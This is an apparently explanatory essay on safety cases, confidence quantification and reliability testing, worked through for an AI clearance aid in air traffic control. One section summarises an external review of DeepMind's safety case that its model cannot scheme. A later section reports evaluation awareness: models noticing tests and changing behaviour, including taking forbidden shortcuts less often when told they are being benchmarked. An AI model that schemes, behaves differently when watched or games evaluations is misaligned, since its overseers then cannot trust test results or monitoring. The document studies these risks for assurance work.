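Writing the case out makes it easy to see that leaf 4 is its weakest point. The two proofs are excellent evidence for leaves 1 and 2, but they provide none for leaf 4. Leaf 5 is also weaker than it looks, because a manual specifies what supervisors should do but doesn't show that they will do it when they are busy.

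Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems don't fit this format well. Traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification, a stable design and known ways of failing, but developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that wrote the safety case. The aid would avoid this update problem under EASA's proposed ban on learning during operation, as long as its makers control the updates.

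Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence about very rare failures. Engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, they say, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They advise trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. The case above follows this advice, since no leaf depends on the network performing well. It depends instead on the filter's environment model and the controller.

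### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants the system approved. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and tend to find the support they look for. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has raised this objection for years. She proposes that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the official review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case, finished the year before the accident, had missed the fire risk, and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, so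 they treated the work as paperwork. An independent adviser had endorsed the case without checking it properly.

The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can pass review and still leave everyone involved wrongly believing that the system is safe. A single accident cannot show that safety cases do more harm than good, and Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, have the people who run the system write them, and rename them "risk cases".

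*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how reviewers of assurance cases that run to hundreds of pages must first extract the argument, work that the field calls "industrial archaeology". This can lead to superficial reviews that focus on presentation instead of reasoning.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

One reply to Leveson's objection is to include defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, in the assurance case itself. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the exception "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up".

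There are several possible reasons to doubt the case for the clearance aid. The recorded flights behind leaf 3 may all come from one summer, which would weaken the evidence. The filter may make controllers less careful, which would cast doubt on leaf 4 itself. The hazard analysts may have missed a route to harm, which would undermine the step from the five leaves to the main claim.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented a method built around defeaters. It keeps the tree of claims but requires stricter reasoning, preferably deductive, so that the main claim must be true if everything below it is. Whoever writes the case must also search for defeaters and record how they answered each one. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a defeater may be defeated in turn by showing that it is mistaken, mitigated by changing the system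 or the case, or left as a residual doubt.

The method's standard is indefeasibility. A case meets it when no credible new information would change the assessment, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. This falls short of certainty, because sensors still fail at random and evidence is never quite conclusive. But any remaining doubt must pose a negligible risk, and whoever writes the case must show that it does.

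For judging evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use measures of confirmation, such as the logarithm of

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

where *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence. The ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the two are equal, the logarithm is 0 and the evidence is worthless. In the earlier invented example about over-reliance, 90 percent of adequate designs and 80 percent of inadequate ones got a "yes" from their makers, which scores only 0.05 with logarithms to base 10. The independent inspection, at 90 and 10 percent, scores 0.95.

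The clearance aid's case cannot meet the standard of indefeasibility before someone tests leaf 4. If a trial found that controllers accept one in 10 of the unsafe proposals that pass the filter, the rate would be five accepted unsafe clearances per million, and the main claim would be false. Such a result is plainly credible new information. The makers also cannot treat the question as a residual doubt, because an error of this size would put the aid at five times its target.

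The standard still depends on someone's judgement of what is credible. The Nimrod team would probably have said in good faith that no credible doubt remained. A list of defeaters includes only those that someone thought of and was willing to write down.

Records of defeaters are also poor in practice. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that people identify and document defeaters in ad hoc ways, often without noting who raised a doubt, on what grounds or how the team resolved it. They used the papers to derive 16 criteria for a good record, then designed a standard card that covers them. They tried the card on two systems but have not yet tested whether it helps the people who use it.

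### What six reviewers found by reading

Another response is to have outsiders review the case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The case argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, since it did poorly on tasks designed to measure them.

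*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They ran no new tests of the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

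Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The team then examined what the case was meant to cover and tried to draw a model of the system it described. Two members checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Others weighed the evidence, read the cited literature and looked for counterexamples.

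Many of the problems were matters of definition. The case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The claim was also stronger in the diagram of the argument, where the model "could not" cause such harm, than in the abstract, where the models were "almost certainly incapable" of it. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

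The most serious finding concerned a premise in the first branch, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy.

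They then found counterexamples in the public record in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

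Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's exceeded it, and one counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents and restrict the premise to deliberate harm. It would then need evidence for that narrower premise, which the paper also lacks.

In the second branch, DeepMind had used 11 tasks to measure situational awareness, but nine of them tested essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the measured behaviour on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the ability in real use.

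The published list contains 20 defeaters. DeepMind had raised half of them itself, which is more candour than one would expect given Leveson's objection. But it neither resolved those defeaters nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, so the case is unfinished under Assurance 2.0.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original conclusion lacks justification:

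- The test results cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities.
- The paper relies on human oversight without specifying it or showing that it works.
- Tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls changes and who can stop a deployment.

None of the counter-cases attempts to show that the model will cause harm. It may well be as incapable as DeepMind concluded. By reading, the reviewers could establish that the conclusion did not follow from the evidence, but not whether it was true. Their doubts differ in what it would take to settle them:

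| Doubt | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm? | A definition |
| Which system and which deployment does the claim cover? | Information that DeepMind already has |
| Can people under ordinary oversight cause severe harm? | Records of past accidents |
| Would a model that fails the test tasks also lack the ability in real use? | New tests of the complete system under realistic conditions |
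| Did the model perform below its true ability? | New experiments designed to bring out its full ability |
| Would the people and software overseeing the model notice a problem? | Measurements of how well they do |

Only new evidence could resolve the doubts about the test tasks, the model's true ability and the quality of oversight. More testing of the same sort might not be enough, since Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a system's outward behaviour alone can never justify a decision with such high stakes. Similarly, a reviewer of the clearance aid could find within an hour of reading the table of leaves that leaf 4 has no support, but would need new evidence to learn how many unsafe proposals controllers accept.

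The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important flaws in a published case with modest effort. It is weaker evidence for the method used, Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield helped to invent it and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Many of the concerns had already come up when the reviewers first read the paper, especially among those with experience in AI and safety assurance. The reviewers left a few significant points from that first reading out of the structured review for lack of time. The two who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its output "not directly useful".

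Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They recommend that developers give reviewers a model of the system, the hazard log and the conditions that would invalidate the case. They also recommend several rounds of challenge and response. A single round takes four person-months, so a company in a hurry to release a model may not want several.

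### Putting a number on confidence

The simplest way to calculate confidence in a finished case is to multiply together the confidence in each leaf. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the aid's five leaves and treats them as independent, confidence in the case is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. With 50 such leaves, it would be about 8 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this method but now recommend it only in special situations, because it gives a very low number for any large argument, almost regardless of how the argument is built.

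Their newer method depends on how the smaller claims support the larger one. Suppose testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply to 0.5 percent (5 percent of 10 percent), which leaves 99.5 percent confidence. But if the assessor is only 90 percent confident that the methods are independent and adequate together, the total drops to about 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone.

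A Bayesian network can represent a weakness that two pieces of evidence share. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and arrows show which statements affect which. Suppose two analyses of the clearance aid use the same flight records, and there is a 10 percent chance that the records are unrepresentative. Each analysis goes wrong 5 percent of the time with good records and 50 percent of the time with bad ones, which averages 9.5 percent. Treating the analyses as independent puts the chance that both are wrong at 0.9 percent. The network gives

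0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.7 percent

which is three times as much.

Subjective logic distinguishes disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Eighteen successes and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With no observations, uncertainty is 1, which would be the appropriate value for leaf 4.

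Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give rules for carrying such opinions through an entire case. The rules are compositional, meaning that they derive the opinion on each claim from the opinions on its parts. Each link in the tree also gets an opinion, which expresses how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true. In their example, they give every link 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty, and assume that if a premise is false, the conclusion is false too.

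The main claim in the example holds only if two smaller claims hold. The first rests on an intermediate claim, which rests on one item of evidence. The second holds if either of two safety measures works.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first claim | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Intermediate claim | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| **First claim** | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
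| Evidence for measure A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Measure A works | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Evidence for measure B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Measure B works | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| **Second claim** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Main claim** | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Each link reduces belief by about 5 percent, so 0.90 becomes 0.86 and then 0.82. The belief that at least one of the alternatives works is 0.76 + 0.57 − 0.76 × 0.57 = 0.90, and the next link reduces it to 0.85. The combined belief in the two claims is the product 0.82 × 0.85 = 0.70 plus a share of the uncertainty, and one more link reduces it to 0.74.

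The calculation shows where confidence is lost. Even with perfect evidence at every leaf, belief in the main claim would be only 0.86, and the whole shortfall would come from the links. But Herd and colleagues chose 0.95 for illustration, and a real assessor would have to justify a value for each link. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of opinions grows with the size of the argument. Their rules for combining evidence also assume that sources are independent, which is false when several measurements use the same data.

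### Numbers that ought to worry a decision-maker

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 earlier techniques for calculating confidence. They altered the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave results that did not make sense in at least one case.

One technique scores how sufficient the support for a claim is, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence that each was under control, and the main claim scored 0.80. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, which the technique still treats as acceptable, because the good evidence for the other 20 hazards outweighed the bad. They then merged 19 of those 20 hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the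 score fell to 0.08.

Another technique, based on Bayesian networks, gave 89.5 percent confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85 percent confident that the hazard list was complete. Lowering confidence in the list to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4 percent. An assessor with almost no confidence in the hazard list would not be that confident in the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples do not threaten their own method, because assessors must first decide whether the argument is logically sound and calculate only if it is. Assessors would reject a case with a distrusted hazard list before calculating anything. Even if they did calculate, the method would multiply by their confidence in the list and give a figure close to zero. This answers the counterexamples, but it means that assessors must catch the serious flaws by judgement and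 use the number only to grade arguments that have already passed.

Words can mislead as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, and that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk that did not capture engineers' serious concerns. They conclude that numbers are useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help.

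A formula they recommend shows why confidence matters so much for rare failures. If *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

*P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose the clearance aid leads to one accepted unsafe clearance per million proposals if its case is correct, and 50 per million if the case is wrong, because controllers then accept everything that passes the filter. With 90 percent confidence in the case, the expected rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 per million, almost six times the target. With 99 percent confidence, it is still about 1.5. To meet the target at that confidence, the case would have to establish a rate of about 0.5 per million. The result depends heavily on *P*, which is a subjective judgement but can also serve as a starting point for statistics on later tests.

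### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

There is little controlled evidence, and most of it concerns the calculations. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 points. Their answers differed from those of the technique under study by about as much. This is encouraging, but the experimenters appear to have used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it, and agreement with students does not show that the judgements were right.

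In a survey about another technique, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and then said whether the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that respondents may try to please the researchers, and that the experts had no data on accuracy to base their answers on.

Neither study compared decisions made with and without an assurance case, and no published experiment appears to have done so. An experiment could give two groups of assessors the same evidence about systems with known flaws, as an assurance case for one group and as ordinary reports for the other, and count how many systems each group approved. Assessors might notice gaps more easily when the argument is clear, or they might be persuaded to overlook them.

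Graydon and Holloway propose testing a technique for assessing confidence by checking whether systems with higher assessed confidence later have fewer accidents. Accident records offer little help for now, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. They also suggest a more modest test that needs no accident data, in which different assessors apply the technique to the same argument. If they do not arrive at similar levels of confidence, the technique does not measure confidence in the argument.

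## What a small amount of failure-free testing adds to an argument

The makers of the clearance aid may run a prototype for several weeks without an accepted unsafe clearance, and they will want to count this as evidence in the assurance case. How much it adds depends on how rare failures must be and how strong the argument was before the test.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Write *p* for the probability that one trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent, a system passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor can exclude a failure probability of *p* with 95 percent confidence if a system that bad would pass the whole test at most 5 percent of the time:

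(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The number of failure-free trials needed is therefore

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Excluding a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 failure-free trials, and excluding one in a million takes about 3 million. For the clearance aid, a trial is a proposal that a controller handles, and a failure is an unsafe proposal that the controller accepts. At one proposal a minute, 3 million proposals would take one controller 50,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

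The test is also hard to pass. An aid that exactly met its target would get through 3 million proposals without a failure only 5 percent of the time. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a failure rate less than a quarter of the target. If one failure occurred, the makers would need about 4.7 million proposals instead of 3 million to support the same claim.

Civil aviation limits its most critical systems much more strictly, to less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, one of two 1993 papers that made this problem well known, Littlewood and Strigini point out that the limit is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 percent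 chance of one such failure in 30 years. But they calculate that an observer with no prior beliefs who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

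Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

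Testing faster than real time helps if a system makes few decisions per hour. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. The clearance aid makes perhaps one proposal a minute, and if its software needs a tenth of a second for each, it can work through 3 million in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli caution that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A program could check the separation between aircraft, but any test that includes the controller must run at the controller's pace.

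This is a good reason to test the parts of the case separately. The assurance case for the aid assumed that at most 50 unsafe proposals per million get past the filter. To support that figure, the rule requires 60,000 replayed proposals with none getting past, which takes less than two hours of computing. Measuring the controllers' miss rate requires experiments with people, which need their own sample sizes.

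### What the argument contributes

The rule of three ignores everything the assessor knew before the test. Bayes' theorem takes it into account. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that a particular fault is absent, and let *q* be the probability that the fault, if present, causes a failure in any one trial. After *n* trials without failure, confidence that the fault is absent is

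*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The denominator is the total probability of a clean test, which occurs if the fault is absent or if it is present but has not caused a failure.

An assessor might be 90 percent sure that the aid never works from an outdated clearance, and think that this fault, if present, would cause a failure once in 10,000 proposals. A fault with that failure rate has a 37 percent chance of causing no failures in 10,000 proposals. A failure-free test of that length therefore raises the assessor's confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 96 percent. An assessor who started at 50 percent would reach only 73 percent after the same test.

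| Confidence before the test | After 100 trials | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

A hundred trials make almost no difference in any row. But if the fault caused a failure once in 100 proposals, 300 failure-free trials would raise confidence from 90 to more than 99 percent. A short trial of the aid therefore protects well against faults that cause frequent failures, but very little against those that rarely cause one.

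### The worst prior an assessor can defend

The 96 percent figure also depends on *q*, which an assessor seldom knows. If a fault caused only two failures per million proposals, the aid would still miss its target, but 10,000 failure-free trials would raise confidence only from 90 to 90.2 percent.

A full Bayesian analysis deals with this by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can justify such a detailed distribution, and that when the data contain few or no failures, the invented details strongly affect the result. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) credits to Bishop and colleagues, Strigini and Povyakalo, and Zhao and colleagues.

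The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than *g*". Infinitely many distributions fit this statement. The assessor then reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

For a test without failures, the worst distribution has only two points. The 90 percent sits exactly at *g*, because the assessor has claimed nothing better. The other 10 percent sits just above *p*, the highest failure rate that the assessor is willing to accept. A system there breaks the requirement by so little that a test can hardly tell it from one that meets it. If *c* is now the confidence in *g*, the result is

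*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / (*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a self-driving car that its makers intend to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded needs 69 million miles without a fatal accident to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND method requires with no prior argument.

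For the clearance aid, a prior argument that gave 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 100 million would reduce the test from 3 million proposals to about 755,000, which is still far more than a short trial. After 10,000 failure-free proposals, confidence that the aid meets its target would have risen from 90 to 90.1 percent.

The method also limits what an assessor can claim, because no amount of failure-free testing will support a failure rate below *g*. Any failure greatly increases the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after one fatal accident, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 per billion miles, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. The cautious assessor has to consider that most of the 90 percent may belong to a car as safe as technology allows. Such a car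 would almost never have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is less safe than that.

One can object that nobody believes the worst distribution, and that a regulator who insists on it may keep a good system out of use for years. Zhao and colleagues reasonably answer that an assessor with more evidence can add that evidence as a further constraint and get a less pessimistic result. Their method at least makes the assessor state and defend the belief that shortens the test. They also warn against reusing the worst case from one calculation in another. The distribution that gives the lowest confidence in a limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and swapping them makes the result too optimistic.

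### Where the 90 percent comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on history: of the similar systems that passed similar checks, what fraction later turned out to be free of safety faults? Littlewood and Strigini work out how much such a record is worth. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

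(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Eight successes in eight past projects give a 90 percent chance that the next project will succeed, and a 99 percent chance requires 98 out of 98. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and no accepted measure of similarity exists for software. Each success also takes a long time to establish, because people must use a system millions of times before anyone knows that it fails less than once in a million uses.

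The clearance aid has no such record. Stroeve and colleagues found no AI system with a medium level of automation in operation in aviation, and with *n* = 0 the formula gives 50 percent. From that starting point, the conservative method requires almost 3 million failure-free proposals, so the prior argument barely reduces the testing needed.

The makers could reply that their proof about the filter is better than a track record. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs did not yet give practically complete assurance for any problem. That now looks too severe for small programs, some of which proof checkers can verify in seconds. But their deeper objection, that a proof concerns only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, still applies to the filter and its environment model.

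Regulators have dealt in different ways with the difficulty of demonstrating very high software reliability. The airborne software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors because the available methods of estimating them were not reliable enough. It calls for good development practice instead, which they think falls far short of the assurance needed. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed more safety than that had to add separate protection. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. The nuclear rule seems the most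 honest because it limits the claim to what evidence can support.

A small amount of failure-free testing can also justify a limited next step. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior beliefs, 100,000 failure-free proposals give a 91 percent chance that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free, but only a 9 percent chance for the next million. Bishop and colleagues have built a scheme for self-driving cars around this idea. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as deployment in stages, in which the operator keeps exposure low at first and expands as safe operation accumulates. The aid could start in one quiet sector, but this only limits the harm from an early failure, and the controllers and passengers in that sector would still be taking part in the test.

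### Whether the trials resemble use

All these calculations assume that the trials are representative of real use. Suppose 2 percent of real proposals, but none of the test proposals, are made during thunderstorms, and the aid and its controllers fail once in 1,000 proposals during storms. The overall failure rate is then at least 20 per million, and no number of fair-weather trials would detect those storm failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that reliability measured in one environment does not predict reliability in another, because nobody knows how to compare the demands the two environments make on software.

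A replay of recorded traffic no longer shows what would have happened next once the aid proposes a clearance that the original controller did not give. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for a monitor that makes a car brake, since a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to model the alternative, so the test results depend on the model's assumptions.

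A test can also mislead if its log records failures without their type. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. In the aid's log, "wrong output" could mean an unsafe clearance or a safe one that the filter withheld.

### Whether the system stays the same

Developers who fix a fault found during testing would like to count the trials they ran before the fix. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier trials provide no evidence about whether it did. Repeated fixing is also a slow way to reach very high reliability, because the faults that cause failures most often are fixed first and the rest take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need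 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and the last of these faults would take 340,000 years to appear.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's record can reduce the testing a new version needs. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, which is enough to support the claim above. The table shows how many further miles version B needs to support the same claim.

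| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further failure-free miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 percent, B needs more testing than A did, even though A's record counts in B's favour. This is because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence in A's design, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse.

Retraining the aid's network could change its proposals in any traffic situation, so 99 percent confidence in a new version would need a strong argument.

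### Whether failures are independent

Successive proposals often concern the same aircraft, so their outcomes may be related. If proposals come in groups of 20 that are either all safe or all unsafe, 3 million proposals amount to only 150,000 independent trials. A clean result would then rule out only failure rates above one in 50,000, which is 20 times the target. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such tests.

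Developers sometimes assume another kind of independence to avoid long tests. Two teams could each build a network for the aid, and the screen would show only proposals that both networks judged safe. If each network wrongly passed one proposal in 1,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each network would seem to be enough.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli report. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. If each network made all its mistakes in the hardest 1 percent of traffic, and was wrong in a tenth of those cases, each would still have an error rate of one in 1,000. But both would be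 wrong once in 10,000 proposals, 100 times more often than the developers had calculated. To find the true figure, they would have to count joint failures directly, which takes as much testing as before.

### Systems that may recognise a test

A language model can behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested. This is of little concern for a network that receives only the positions and speeds of aircraft, but it would matter if the makers built the aid around a language model.

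*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often state that they are in an evaluation, speculate about what it is testing, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Suppose a model suspected a test in 90 percent of trials and never failed when it did. Only the other 10 percent would be informative, so 3 million failure-free trials would count as 300,000 and exclude a failure rate of one in 100,000. Monitoring the model in use could catch failures that the test missed. But the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article about its tests of models before deployment, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

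The 90 percent example is a worst case, and the truth may be far from it, because a model can suspect a test without acting differently. Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives hardly any estimate of the effect's size or direction. In a small, tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told two models that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

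The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models at OpenAI in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. An assessor therefore cannot correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin.

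The statistics depend on whether the model behaves differently in tests and in real use. If it suspected a test equally often in both, and reacted the same way, the trials would still represent use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison measures the difference directly, but it needs data from real use, which a new system does not have. The makers of the aid could approximate such data by connecting it to live radar and recording its proposals without showing them to anyone. They could then estimate how often the aid makes an unsafe proposal in real traffic, but not how many of those proposals a controller would accept.

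## Predicting human performance from the design

The safety case for the clearance aid still has no evidence about how many unsafe proposals controllers accept. An experiment could provide it, but would require controllers, time and a working prototype, so the makers may try to predict the number from the design. One common prediction is that controllers will catch more errors if the aid shows the reasons for its proposals.

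### The case for showing reasons

The European and American lists of criteria both include transparency, meaning how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Many designers expect transparency to make a system safer to supervise. According to slides on a NASA website, more automation causes greater problems when it fails, but transparency can reduce them by supporting situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

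The inference from transparency to safety has four steps:

1. The display shows the reasons for a proposal.
2. The controller reads and understands them.
3. The controller notices when they are bad.
4. The controller rejects or corrects the proposal, so fewer unsafe clearances reach pilots.

An assessor can tell from the design documents whether the display will show reasons. The other three steps are predictions about people, and each is plausible, but they all have to hold. If each of the four steps succeeded for 90 percent of the unsafe proposals that reached it, controllers would catch about 66 percent (0.9⁴) of unsafe proposals this way.

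Controllers can sometimes manage the middle steps. Procter and colleagues showed them Project Bluebird's agents at work, with displays that marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers noticed that the rule-based agent Hawk was being cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, the faster aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. However, excessive caution is not the kind of mistake that causes collisions. The controllers were also there to comment on the agents, whereas a controller at work has traffic to handle.

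### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model for deciding what a display should show. The model is based partly on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them and predicts what comes next. The table applies the model's three levels to an invented proposal from the clearance aid.

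| Level | Content | On the aid's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | Flight A: turn right 20 degrees to pass behind Flight B |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Both flights are at the same level and their paths cross in six minutes; a left turn would enter closed airspace |
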